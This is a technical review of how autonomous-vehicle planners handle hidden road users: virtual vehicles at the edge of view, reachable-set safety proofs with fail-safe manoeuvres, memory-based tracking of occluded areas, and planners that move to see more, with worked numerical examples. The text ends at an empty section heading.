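Others besides Intel have placed virtual road users in hidden areas. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) uses virtual cars to warn of danger at junctions with poor visibility. The chip maker NVIDIA proposed the same approach for its own formal safety model, the Safety Force Field.

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a "safety procedure", which for a car normally means braking firmly while staying on course. A road user's "claimed set" is all the space it could occupy, moment by moment, if it braked at least as hard as its safety procedure requires, up to its physical limit. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must do at least as much to prevent the overlap as their safety procedures would. Unlike the basic RSS rules, the model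 does not calculate separate safe distances lengthwise and sideways.

To handle occlusion, Nistér and colleagues assume invisible road users at blind corners and behind parked vehicles, wherever one could reasonably expect them. This covers a child between parked cars, whom Intel's lane-based method misses. For an inattentive pedestrian, the safety procedure may even be to run in any direction as fast as possible. A "reasonable" limit on the invisible person's speed then keeps the ego vehicle from crawling everywhere, but Nistér and colleagues do not give a value for it.

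The limit on a hidden car's assumed speed matters more here than in RSS, because the Safety Force Field constrains both road users when their claimed sets are about to overlap, even if one has the right of way. A car hidden on a side street 5 m from the main road, braking at 6 m/s² with no reaction delay, can stop before the main road only if it is travelling at 28 km/h or less. If the model allows a higher speed, the hidden car's claimed set reaches into the main road, and traffic with priority may have to slow down at every such corner.

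Reaction time is also missing from the model's basic constraints. Nistér and colleagues want each manufacturer to add its own margin, so that a vehicle with slow sensors has to act earlier but meets the same outward standard. This is sensible for vehicles that can see each other, but a human driver hidden behind a wall can't begin to react before the exposure time. NVIDIA's Julia Ng says the proof of safety depends on all road users complying with the model. To comply, the hidden driver would have to slow down in advance for an ego vehicle that may not be there.

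### Waiting until the hidden car appears

Some planners described as occlusion-aware do not place virtual vehicles. *Occlusion-Aware Path Planning for Collision Avoidance* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2023) applies RSS to a hidden car only after the ego vehicle detects it. Its planner treats obstacles as sources of a repulsive force, so a car that suddenly appears can push the planned path sharply sideways. In a simulation at 30 m/s, two conventional versions swerved by more than 11 m. Using RSS distances to shift the reaction from steering to braking removed the swerve and slowed the car to 23.5 m/s.

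This improves stability, but all the braking came after the hidden car appeared. The method would not help OSCAR, whose brakes are so weak that it has to slow down before a hidden car comes into view.

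## Proving a trajectory safe against every possible hidden vehicle

Each virtual vehicle in Intel's method has a single speed, so the software has to try many virtual vehicles. Orzechowski and colleagues had already avoided this in 2018 by giving each virtual vehicle a range of positions, headings and speeds. Their software calculates every place that a vehicle within those ranges could occupy over the next few seconds. If the ego vehicle's planned motion stays clear of all these places, no such vehicle can collide with it.

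A road user's reachable set contains every position or state it could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. Calculating this set exactly takes too long in a moving car, so the software calculates a somewhat larger set that contains it. The extra states can make the car too cautious, but they can't invalidate the safety proof.

### From the edge of view to a virtual vehicle

Like Intel's method, this one lays an outline of the observed area over a map of the lanes, with their directions of travel and priority rules. The software lists the edges of view, where the outline crosses a lane, and discards the following:

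- edges on lanes that neither cross the ego vehicle's route nor lead to it;
- edges where traffic drives out of the observed area;
- edges on lanes without right of way;
- edges behind the ego vehicle in its own lane;
- all but the foremost of several edges on the same side of the same lane.

As with Intel's virtual vehicles, the foremost edge covers any vehicle that starts farther back. Keeping an edge that doesn't matter only wastes computing time.

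Each remaining edge $e$ gets one virtual vehicle, described by three ranges:

$$s_e(0) \in [s_1, s_2], \qquad \psi_e(0) \in [\psi_{\min}, \psi_{\max}], \qquad v_e(0) \in [v_{\min}, v_{\max}]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two ends of the edge, $\psi$ is the heading and $v$ is the speed. In the simulations, the speed ranged from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and the heading was within 22.5° of its central value.

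Orzechowski and colleagues considered creating a large number of virtual vehicles at random instead, but a sample cannot prove that the vehicles it leaves out are harmless. A large number of vehicles also gives the planner more to process. *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on learned predictions of hidden traffic, notes that redundant guesses produce many candidate trajectories.

### Two reachable sets and their intersection

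The calculation builds on *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (Althoff and Magdici, 2016), which computes two reachable sets for each vehicle that the sensors can see. Orzechowski and colleagues extended both sets to cover ranges of starting states.

One set comes from the limit on acceleration. Tyres can transmit only so much force, whether the driver brakes, accelerates or steers. A vehicle that starts at position $s_0$ with velocity $v_0$, and never exceeds the acceleration $a_{\max}$ in any direction, must be inside a disc after time $t$. The disc has the centre $c(t)$ and the radius $r(t)$:

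$$c(t) = s_0 + v_0 t, \qquad r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max} t^2$$

If the speed is uncertain, the software encloses the discs of the slowest and the fastest vehicle in one polygon. Suppose a vehicle travels at 6 to 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 10 m/s². Between 0.1 s and 0.2 s from now, it will be at least $6 \times 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.55$ m and at most $10 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2$ m ahead of its starting point, and will have moved sideways by no more than 0.2 m. The software then rotates this polygon through all possible headings and sweeps it along the edge of view. Because the polygon covers the whole interval, the check also detects any collision between two time steps.

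The other set comes from lane-following and maximum speed. The vehicle may be anywhere across the width of its lane, but it stays on lanes it could follow and does not exceed $v_{\max}$. Since a hidden vehicle may be stationary or already at top speed, its distance $\xi$ along the lane satisfies

$$0 \le \xi(t) \le v_{\max}\, t$$

The software measures this distance along the inside of each bend. Althoff and Magdici previously used the centre line, which underestimates how far a driver who cuts the corner can get. On a right-angled bend with an inner radius of 10 m and a lane width of 3.5 m, the inside edge is 15.7 m long and the centre line is 18.5 m long.

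Each set ignores some of the limits, so each is too large. A vehicle that respects all the limits must be inside both sets, so their intersection still contains every allowed vehicle, and it is much smaller than either set.

Suppose the speed limit on a main road is 14 m/s (50 km/h), so a hidden car may travel at up to 15.4 m/s. After 2 s, the acceleration set extends 51 m along the road and up to 20 m to either side, even if the car starts out parallel to the lane. The lane set extends 31 m and stays on the road. If the ego vehicle needs 2 s to cross, it has to see about 31 m along the main road under the lane set, compared with 51 m under the acceleration set, ignoring vehicle lengths.

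In this example, the lane set provides nearly all the restriction on where the hidden vehicle could be. The acceleration set is more useful for a visible car, because it also gives the minimum distance the car must travel. A car at 10 m/s can't stop in less than 5 m under the assumed braking limit. For a hidden vehicle, the acceleration set mainly limits how quickly the vehicle can move into a neighbouring lane.

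### Keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre available

A check of the next few seconds is not enough by itself, since a car could pass it and then find itself with no safe option. The method therefore requires a fail-safe manoeuvre at all times, and proves by induction that the car always has one:

1. The ego vehicle starts in a safe state with a fail-safe manoeuvre that the software has already verified.
2. Every 0.1 s, the planner proposes a trajectory. It consists of the intended motion for the next 0.1 s, followed by a new fail-safe manoeuvre.
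3. The software checks the whole trajectory against all reachable sets. If nothing overlaps, the ego vehicle carries out the intended part, and the new fail-safe manoeuvre replaces the old one.
4. If something overlaps, the planner moves the intended acceleration step by step toward the fail-safe manoeuvre and checks again. If it finds nothing better, the ego vehicle carries out the last manoeuvre that passed.

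The old manoeuvre stays valid even if a passing lorry has since blocked more of the view, because its check covered every place an allowed vehicle could reach before the manoeuvre ends. Any vehicle now behind the lorry was either visible at the time of the check or hidden behind an edge the check included.

The proof depends heavily on what counts as a safe state. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop on a city street, as long as the car is not crossing or entering another lane. Stopping in the middle of a junction doesn't qualify, so a merging car must be able to complete the merge with enough time to spare.

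Designers also have to decide how hard the vehicle should brake in the fail-safe manoeuvre. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, which gives the reachable sets more time to grow. The table shows this for an ego vehicle at 9 m/s (32 km/h), the desired speed in the simulations, and a hidden car at 15.4 m/s.

| Fail-safe braking | Time to stop | Ego vehicle's braking distance | Distance the hidden car can cover |
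|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 20 m | 69 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.25 s | 10 m | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s | 5 m | 17 m |

Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise. Their car could brake at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, so it could brake harder than the proof assumes.

### Three simulated junctions

All three simulations used junctions based on real ones in southern Germany, and a sensor with a range of 50 m and perfect perception.

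At a T-junction, the ego vehicle was joining a main road with a limit of 14 m/s from a side road. A container, which the researchers had doubled in size to exaggerate the effect, hid the traffic with priority until the ego vehicle was about 2 m from the lane. Without virtual vehicles, the ego vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 s, saw a car and braked as hard as it could, but too late to stop before the lane. Braking at 8 m/s² over 2 m slows a car only from 32 to 25 km/h, so avoiding a collision depended on the other driver. With virtual vehicles, the ego vehicle slowed down early and stopped to let the car pass. If the road had been clear, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h).

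If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and accelerates again at 2 m/s², slowing to 2.4 m/s delays it by about 2 s. The true delay would be smaller, because a real car would have to slow down for the bend anyway, which the simulated car did not do.

The second scenario was a residential crossroads with a 40 km/h speed limit, where a house hid traffic from the right, which had priority. The ego vehicle slowed down considerably and then crossed safely. Orzechowski and colleagues think this is appropriate for such a dangerous place, and point out that the real junction has traffic lights.

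In the third, a car drove through the same crossroads while the ego vehicle was waiting to turn, and blocked its view of the lane from the east. The ego vehicle slowed down more than before, although it had already seen that part of that lane was empty. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* describes the same weakness in methods that rely mainly on the current view, which may still account for vehicles that could not have stayed hidden until now.

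The ego vehicle had no collisions when virtual vehicles were in place, but it resorted to its fail-safe manoeuvre in every scenario, even with no other traffic. The simple planner did not account for the hidden areas, so the vehicle kept going until the safety check stopped it.

### What the proof leaves out

Such a proof covers only vehicles within the chosen ranges. Orzechowski and colleagues set these ranges to exclude states that are physically impossible or would not lead to an accident for which the ego vehicle is to blame. The result is therefore a worst case among well-behaved drivers, much as with the RSS speed caps.

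The most obvious omission is a driver who speeds by more than 10%. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle needed 2 s to cross and could see 31 m. A hidden car at 70 km/h covers that distance in 1.6 s and arrives while the ego vehicle is still in the way. The method also ignores hidden vehicles that have no right of way, so it doesn't protect against a driver hidden by a hedge who runs a stop sign. Unless the ego vehicle has cut in too closely, the method ignores traffic behind it in the same lane, on the grounds that the rear driver is responsible for keeping a distance.

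The rule about traffic leaving the observed area seems to create a further gap. Read literally, it discards the edge of view straight ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane, because traffic there is driving away. A broken-down car just over a crest would then have no virtual vehicle. This caused no problems in the simulations, where the ego vehicle could stop in about 11 m and normally saw much farther. But on a winding road, a fail-safe manoeuvre might end in an unchecked stretch of road.

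Pedestrians between parked cars are missing too, as are vehicles that reverse into the road.

Errors in the input can also invalidate the proof. The method requires an accurate map, and the ego vehicle must correctly locate itself and detect obstacles and hidden areas. If the map lacks a driveway, the software finds no edge there. The fail-safe manoeuvre also needs enough grip, which an icy road may not provide.

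The proof is still useful, because a car that has passed the check is safe from an unlimited number of possible hidden vehicles. But anyone who quotes the result should include the ranges.

### Adding traffic rules, cyclists and pedestrians

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) closed several of these gaps. Their method places a stationary virtual vehicle at the edge of view in the ego vehicle's own lane, which covers the car beyond the crest. It also adds virtual cyclists and pedestrians, and engineers can mark other places where people may appear, such as doors.

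Their main change is to turn traffic rules into separate constraints that an engineer can adjust or switch off. Most of these rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. For instance, vehicles may not reverse, must give way where others have priority, and must leave a safe distance when they merge in front of the ego vehicle. Switching off a rule makes the reachable sets larger, but the proof still holds. An engineer who does not trust hidden drivers to give way can therefore switch off the priority rule. Orzechowski and colleagues had instead left those drivers out of the calculation.

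Under the safe-distance rule, the software subtracts the protected space in front of the ego vehicle from the reachable set. Overestimating this space would remove places where a law-abiding driver could be, so Koschi and Althoff use a calculation that, if anything, underestimates it.

Their default limits are:

| Road user | Highest speed | Highest acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 120% of the speed limit | 8 m/s² |
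| Cyclist | 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 3.5 m/s² |
| Pedestrian | 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 1 m/s² |

The pedestrian speed limit is slightly above the walking speed in the Braunschweig formula, but it excludes the child running at 10 km/h in Mobileye's example. By default, pedestrians also stay in the areas where the map allows them. To include a person who steps out from between parked cars, the engineer must add the roadway to those areas or use a fuller model of people crossing the street.

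*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) presents a model for predicting the movements of pedestrians in view. It assumes that people obey the rules until their movements show otherwise. Someone approaching a red light at 1.35 m/s needs about 1.5 m to stop at the assumed deceleration of 0.6 m/s². If the person is closer to the road than that, the model predicts that they will step into it. If they go farther, it predicts that they will cross. Koschi and Althoff use a similar mechanism for all road users. If the sensors measure a driver at 150% of the speed limit, for example, the model assumes a higher limit for that driver from then on.

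This works well for visible road users but cannot help with hidden ones. The software cannot detect that a person behind a van is about to break a rule, so it cannot correct its default limits until the person appears. The defaults therefore matter most for hidden road users.

### Tests with real traffic

Recorded traffic supports the limits fairly well for people and vehicles in view. Koschi and Althoff report that the true paths of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians always stayed inside the predicted sets in earlier tests. For 11 of those pedestrians, Koschi and colleagues used recordings from a moving car and allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in measured speed, which made the sets large and the test easier to pass. The other 389 came from a street scene in Zurich and are better evidence because the allowance was only 0.15 m/s. But the model was meant for people who were walking, and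 these tests did not apply the traffic rules.

Koschi and Althoff also ran the software on public roads in March 2019, when a BMW test vehicle made four drives over a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The software predicted reachable sets 163,715 times for visible road users and 211,863 times for virtual ones, or about seven virtual road users per planning step. A prediction for the next 2 s took about 10 ms on average, which is fast enough for a moving car.

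The software treated the view as a rectangle, extending 100 m lengthwise and 60 m sideways, in which nothing was hidden. It therefore placed every virtual road user at the edge of this area and none behind obstructions inside it, so the drives do not show how a car would behave among parked vans. The researchers also lacked permission to let the software control the car, so they ran the planner on the recordings afterwards. It found a safe trajectory in all but a few situations.

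When real road users broke the assumed limits, the software raised those limits. It raised the maximum speed in 5.8% of predictions for pedestrians, and the speed limit factor in 0.21% of predictions for motor vehicles. The new pedestrian limit averaged 3.4 m/s, including a small margin, compared with the default of 2 m/s. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of all kinds to measurement errors or incomplete maps, and consider the defaults reasonable. But if a meaningful share of the pedestrian violations was real, 2 m/s looks low for a hidden pedestrian.

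In 31% of predictions for cyclists, the software had to drop the rule that they stay in their permitted lanes, in some cases because the map had no lane for them. A visible cyclist without a mapped lane gets a very large reachable set, which makes the car too cautious and in one situation contributed to the planner's failure to find a safe trajectory. The software would not add a virtual cyclist to the same unmapped path, so the car would be unprotected from a cyclist hidden there.

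### Newer planners with the same guarantee

Recent work mostly keeps the fail-safe induction and tries to make the driving smoother. *OA-MPC* (2022) had already built that induction into the planner by requiring every plan to end in a stop. The car rarely carries out the stop because it replans at each time step.

Nyberg and colleagues show why the planner itself should know about hidden areas. In their crest simulation, the car wants to travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s², it can stop within 15 m only from about 41 km/h or less. They compared three versions of the planner:

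- Without any treatment of hidden areas, the car could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest.
- With a separate safety check, it drove on normally for 2 s and then made an emergency stop attempt, whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated hard until the check intervened again.
- With the new planner, which looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre at several points along each candidate trajectory, it slowed down early and the check never had to intervene.

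The last two versions are equally safe under the model's assumptions, but they differ in comfort and probably in how well a driver behind could cope. This addresses the abrupt behaviour that Orzechowski and colleagues saw in their simulations.

Planning the fail-safe manoeuvre together with the intended one can also save travel time. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that calculates an exploratory trajectory and a fallback trajectory side by side, using reachable sets for virtual vehicles. According to its project page, the car crossed a simulated junction in dense traffic in 12.5 s without dropping below 1.6 m/s. Two other planners took 16.4 s and 17.9 s and nearly stopped. One junction is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the slowdown comes from the planner rather than the worst-case assumption.

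*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not use lanes. It assumes that a hidden obstacle may move in any direction at up to a known speed $\bar v$, so the area to avoid after a time $s$ is the hidden area expanded outward by $\bar v s$ plus a safety margin. The software sits between any existing controller and a robot's motors, and changes a command only as much as necessary to keep a backup manoeuvre available. The paper proves that if the backup manoeuvre avoids these expanding areas and ends in a suitable safe state, the software can always find a valid command, because the backup itself is one.

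The theorem assumes that the backup manoeuvre will pass the check again after every change in the shape of the hidden areas. This is a demanding condition because new observations can change that shape suddenly. The practical version also checks only selected moments, so unlike the polygons of Orzechowski and colleagues, it does not rule out a collision between those moments.

In the most crowded simulations, the software brought one type of robot to its goal in 86% of trials and another in 70%. These rates were higher than those of any other method that strictly enforced all its constraints. The remaining trials ended in a collision or with no valid command. The theorem rules out both outcomes when its conditions hold, so the failed trials must have violated at least one of them.

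Lanes are also of little help in car parks. Chung, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Exact, Efficient, and Safe Occlusion-Aware Planning Using AH-Polyhedrons*, consider cars that park themselves in places where drivers follow few rules, obstructions are common and an overcautious car can get stuck. They calculate the reachable sets exactly, so the car does not have to avoid space that no hidden road user could reach. Their method also does not assume that others follow the road, which matters because a hidden car may well be backing out of a parking space.

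## Ruling out hidden road users by remembering what was seen

The method of Orzechowski and colleagues uses only the current view, so it can slow the ego vehicle down for hidden vehicles that could not have reached their assumed positions unseen. Software that also stores earlier views can rule out such vehicles without assuming that other people drive any more carefully.

### The update rule

The software keeps a set $H_t$ of all the states that a hidden road user could be in at time $t$. A state may be just a position, or a position and a speed. At the start, the set covers every part of the road outside the ego vehicle's view. At each time step, the software expands the set to its reachable set, to allow for movement since the last step. It then removes whatever the sensors now see to be free:

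$$H_{t+\Delta t} = R(H_t, \Delta t) \setminus F_{t+\Delta t}$$

Here $R(H_t, \Delta t)$ is the set reachable from $H_t$ after a time step $\Delta t$, and $F_{t+\Delta t}$ is the area the sensors detect as free at the new time. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024) prove that the updated set always contains every hidden road user who keeps to the assumed motion limits. Such a road user must be somewhere they could have reached from the previous set, and can't be in $F_{t+\Delta t}$.

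Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a road. Vehicles in the far lane drive at up to 15 m/s and do not reverse. At first, the ego vehicle sees that this lane is empty for 60 m. Then a lorry in the near lane hides everything beyond 10 m. After 3 s, the lorry has moved far enough to reveal 40 m of empty lane.

| Time | Nearest possible vehicle after expanding the set | Lane now seen to be free | Nearest possible vehicle with memory | Without memory |
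|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 60 m | 60 m | 60 m |
| 1 s | 45 m | 10 m | 45 m | 10 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |

If the ego vehicle needs 2 s to cross, it can set off after 1 s with memory, because the nearest possible hidden vehicle is then 45 m away and would take 3 s to arrive. Without memory, it has to allow for a vehicle only 10 m away and must wait until the lorry has moved. Both versions assume the same top speed. The remembered free stretch shrinks by 15 m every second, so if the lorry stayed where it was, the memory would no longer help after 3.3 s.

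### Tracking speed as well as position

Wang, Burger and Stiller (2021), in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, also track how fast a hidden vehicle could be going. They divide each hidden stretch of lane into cells that cover 0.2 m of road and 1 m/s of speed. A 30 m stretch with speeds up to 13 m/s has about 2,000 cells. At each time step, the software updates them as follows:

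1. It expands each cell to allow for braking at up to 4 m/s² and acceleration at up to 3 m/s². After 0.5 s, for example, a vehicle that was between 20.0 and 20.2 m along the lane at 9 to 10 m/s will be between 24.0 and 25.6 m, at 7 to 11.5 m/s.
2. It splits the expanded cells, which now overlap, and merges pieces that fall in the same place on the grid. This makes the set slightly too large but keeps the number of cells manageable.
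3. It deletes every cell that includes a position the sensors can now see.

Remembering what was seen usually rules out fast hidden vehicles first. If an obstruction hides 10 m of lane and the ego vehicle can see both ends, a vehicle that has stayed hidden for 2 s can't have averaged more than 5 m/s. As the ego vehicle moves, the hidden stretch moves too, which exposes slow vehicles as well.

Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles with random accelerations in each of three scenes, and the tracked set covered all those still hidden. The test was fairly easy because a vehicle that accelerates at random seldom stays at its limits for long.

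They then compared their method with that of Orzechowski and colleagues, using an ego vehicle that approached at 10 m/s. The tracked set was almost empty after about 3.5 s when the vehicle merged into a main street past a stationary obstruction, and after about 2.5 s when a slow-moving car blocked the view at a crossroads. In both cases the ego vehicle braked less and drove faster than without memory. The published speed curves show the improvement, but the paper does not state how much time the vehicle saved.

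Remembering what was seen did not help at the corner of a wall, where the ego vehicle cannot see one end of the hidden stretch of road. A new vehicle can enter there at any moment and at any permitted speed, so the worst case can never be ruled out. Memory therefore helps with obstructions that hide a short section of road, such as poles, bushes and other vehicles, but not with the building at a blind junction in the RSS paper.

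Speed is particularly important on motorways, where the thesis *Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Highway Driving* reports that earlier methods cause frequent excessive braking. The thesis instead tracks limits on the speed of hidden traffic, as do Nyberg, van Haastregt and Tumova (2024) in *Highway-Driving with Safe Velocity Bounds on Occluded Traffic*. For example, suppose the ego vehicle and a lorry beside it are both travelling at 25 m/s, and the lorry has hidden 30 m of the next lane for 5 s. A vehicle that has been hidden all along must have covered between 95 and 155 m, so its average speed was between 19 and 31 m/s. The ego vehicle can therefore rule out a stationary vehicle there.

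### The left turn with and without memory

*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) represents hidden road users as moving points that can be anywhere in the lane, rather than assuming that hidden vehicles follow its middle. This covers obstacles of every shape and orientation. In simulated junctions from CommonRoad, a public collection of test scenarios, tracking them this way significantly reduced the time needed to cross.

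*Share the Unseen* extends this work to vehicles that receive information from a roadside sensor, and returns to the left turn by Orzechowski and colleagues. A building and a passing car hide parts of the road, and hidden vehicles may drive at up to 120% of the speed limit. Nyberg and colleagues tested all four combinations:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's sensors only | comes to a full stop | slows down, then turns |
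| With roadside sensor | comes to a full stop | keeps its target speed |

Without memory, the ego vehicle was still waiting after the other car had passed, because another vehicle could have been hidden behind that car. The software with memory ruled out a hidden vehicle there within 2.5 s, and only the building still forced the ego vehicle to slow down.

Without memory, the roadside sensor made no difference to the ego vehicle's speed, because the same stretch of lane was hidden from both the sensor and the vehicle at the critical moment. But the sensor had seen parts of the road a moment earlier, and those observations became useful once the software could remember them.

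The method can also use messages that arrive late or in the wrong order. To allow for movement since the measurement, the software expands the area that the roadside sensor could not see. It then keeps only the hidden states that are also possible according to its own record. For traffic at 15 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s shortens the free stretch of lane by 4.5 m at the end where vehicles could enter.

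Nyberg and colleagues also tried the method with three trucks on a test track belonging to the manufacturer Scania. A tractor with a semitrailer had to swing into the opposite lane to turn right at a T-junction. A construction truck hid that lane from both the turning tractor and a parked tractor acting as the roadside sensor. The software correctly concluded that the lane behind the construction truck was empty, even when several messages were missing. Farther along, where it had no recent message, it assumed that a vehicle might have entered since. The trial showed that the inference works with real sensors, but it did not show how much time the method saves.

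### Moving to see more

Memory is more useful if the ego vehicle has had a good view, and it can often improve its view by changing position. Suppose it is following a lorry 2.5 m wide on a road with lanes 3.5 m wide, and its sensor is in the middle of the roof. From 10 m behind the lorry, it can see 28 m along the middle of the oncoming lane. Moving 0.75 m to the left increases this to 55 m, and then dropping back to 20 m behind the lorry increases it to 110 m.

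*Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller, 2020) describes a planner, designed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, that looks for such positions. The planner considers combinations of paths and accelerations, each followed by firm braking after 1.6 s. It discards every combination that enters the reachable set of a visible or hidden road user, then ranks the rest by comfort, progress and a measure called visibility risk.

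To calculate this risk, the software scatters $N = 50{,}000$ imaginary vehicles over the lanes where other traffic has priority. It ignores those in visible areas and checks which of the others would hit the ego vehicle if everyone kept their present speed:

$$R_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \left(\frac{v_i}{v_{\max}}\right)^2$$

$P_i$ is 1 if imaginary vehicle $i$ would hit the ego vehicle and 0 otherwise, $v_i$ is their relative speed, and $v_{\max}$ is 30 m/s, so a collision at 15 m/s counts a quarter as much as one at 30 m/s. The planner estimates this risk for the present and for the next ten steps of 0.1 s, and gives each step 20% less weight than the one before. The prediction may be wrong, for example if a parked car drives off, but the RSS guarantee still holds because the planner uses the prediction only to choose among actions that have already passed the safety check.

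In a simulation on a curved two-way road, the ego vehicle was behind a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s. When it did not account for visibility risk, it stayed in the middle of its lane and never saw enough to overtake. When it did, it moved to the left edge of the lane, saw that the road was clear and overtook. It gave up overtaking when an oncoming car was too close or when it detected a second slow vehicle in front of the first. Over a kilometre, driving at the desired 15 m/s instead of 6 m/s saves 100 s.

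The gain was smaller at a junction where a parked car hid the road to the right. The ego vehicle kept to the left and braked earlier but more gently. Its average speed was higher than with the method of Orzechowski and colleagues, though Wang and colleagues do not say by how much.

This planner still has to show that the whole overtaking manoeuvre avoids every place oncoming traffic could reach. Suppose the speed limit is 20 m/s in both directions, the lorry is travelling at 12 m/s, and the ego vehicle has to gain 37 m on it to pass and pull in safely. This takes at least 4.6 s, so the ego vehicle needs to see 185 m ahead, far more than the 110 m calculated above. A human driver might pull out anyway and drop back behind the lorry if a car appeared.

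Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, turn this idea into a proof. They treat driving with a limited view as a game in which a hidden pursuer, who always knows where the ego vehicle is, tries to hit it. Real drivers don't behave this way, but a plan that is safe against the pursuer is also safe against a driver with the same physical limits. The proof compares two sets:

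- **The forward hidden set** contains the states that the pursuer could have reached without coming into view.
- **The danger zone** contains the states from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the ego vehicle saw it and responded as well as possible.

The ego vehicle can guarantee its safety exactly when it has a path, clear of other obstacles, along which these two sets never overlap. On such a path, the pursuer must come into view while the ego vehicle can still escape. This condition is less strict than avoiding the pursuer's whole reachable set, because the ego vehicle can choose its response after seeing what the pursuer does. Calculating the danger zone exactly usually takes too long, so the software tests a few escape manoeuvres and treats a state as dangerous if none of them works.

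In a simulated T-junction with a speed limit of 15 m/s, parked trucks hid part of the traffic. When a car came into view with the ego vehicle 8 m from the junction, the ego vehicle accelerated and crossed first. It could still have stopped in time by braking at 8 m/s², so its speed was at most about 11 m/s (41 km/h). When the car appeared earlier, with 15 m to go, the ego vehicle stopped and let it pass. In an overtaking test, the ego vehicle dropped back behind a truck travelling at 12 m/s, pulled out, and accelerated past once it could see far enough. In another run, an oncoming car appeared sooner and the ego vehicle returned to its lane. A comparison planner that avoided the whole reachable set drove more slowly over a blind summit, got stuck at the junction, and never overtook the truck.

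The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The other planner looked 3 s ahead at the junction, when hidden traffic could travel 45 m in that time, and 7.5 s ahead when overtaking, when it could travel 150 m. Orzechowski and colleagues' method needs to verify only a short piece of the intended motion and a fail-safe manoeuvre, so their ego vehicle might have got through the junction. Zhang and Fisac also apply the game to only one hidden road user at a time, and the ego vehicle must still avoid the full reachable sets of any others.

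The 2026 planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* combines this kind of planning with memory. It optimises the drive for the case in which no hidden vehicle appears, but keeps a safe response available for every vehicle that the tracked set still allows. It also takes into account that fewer hidden vehicles will be possible if none has appeared by a certain point. It currently plans only speed, so it can slow down to see more but can't move sideways.

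*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* provides some support for planning that accounts for how the ego vehicle can respond later. In six of eight scenes from real traffic, its search found a possible hidden vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle kept to its plan. In all six, the ego vehicle could still avoid the collision by responding, with some loss of progress or comfort.

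### Missed detections and unseen entrances

Memory makes detection errors more dangerous. In the earlier lorry example, suppose the sensors fail to detect a motorcyclist who is 40 m away at the start and riding at 15 m/s. After 1 s, the motorcyclist is 25 m away and hidden by the lorry, in a stretch that the software wrongly treats as empty. The ego vehicle sets off and needs 2 s to cross, but the motorcyclist arrives in 1.7 s. Without memory, the ego vehicle would have waited because it could see only 10 m of the lane.

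The proof in *Share the Unseen* therefore requires that every area recorded as free really was free. To help ensure this, Nyberg and colleagues count a point as free only after enough measurements to remove the uncertainty. In *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, Theunisse (2024) considers the method from *Foresee the Unseen* unsafe on a real robot, where sensors are noisy, calculations take time and the robot does not follow its path exactly. Theunisse measured these errors on a small wheeled robot and built allowances for them into the calculation. Memory still saved 2.2 s at a junction, and errors in determining the visible area limited performance most. The guarantee is only as strong as the confidence level engineers choose, which sets how much of each error distribution the allowances cover.

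Theunisse also objects to the way Wang, Burger and Stiller track vehicles only along the middle of the lane. A sensor may see the middle of a lane while something hides a motorcycle at the lane's edge. Representing hidden road users as points avoids this problem, but it makes the ego vehicle more cautious because even a hidden sliver of road too narrow for any vehicle counts as possibly occupied. The software in the Scania trial went back to tracking vehicles along the middle of the lane, so it may have the same weakness.

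The software also needs data on where road users can enter a hidden area. A car may come out of a driveway missing from the map, or reverse into a stretch the software has marked as empty. Methods without memory often also assume that vehicles don't reverse, but they would still keep a virtual vehicle at the edge of view.

Pedestrians can enter a hidden area through nearly any door. Suppose the ego vehicle sees that the pavement behind a 5 m van is empty, then loses sight of it. If people can enter only from the two ends and walk at up to 2 m/s, the middle stays clear for 1.25 s. If a house door opens onto that stretch, or someone can get out of the van, the software can't rely on any of it staying clear. Memory helps even less with gaps between parked vehicles, because an approaching car usually hasn't seen into them before. Memory would therefore do little to reduce the slowdown beside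 the campers in the Braunschweig simulations.

### How much memory rules out, and what it costs

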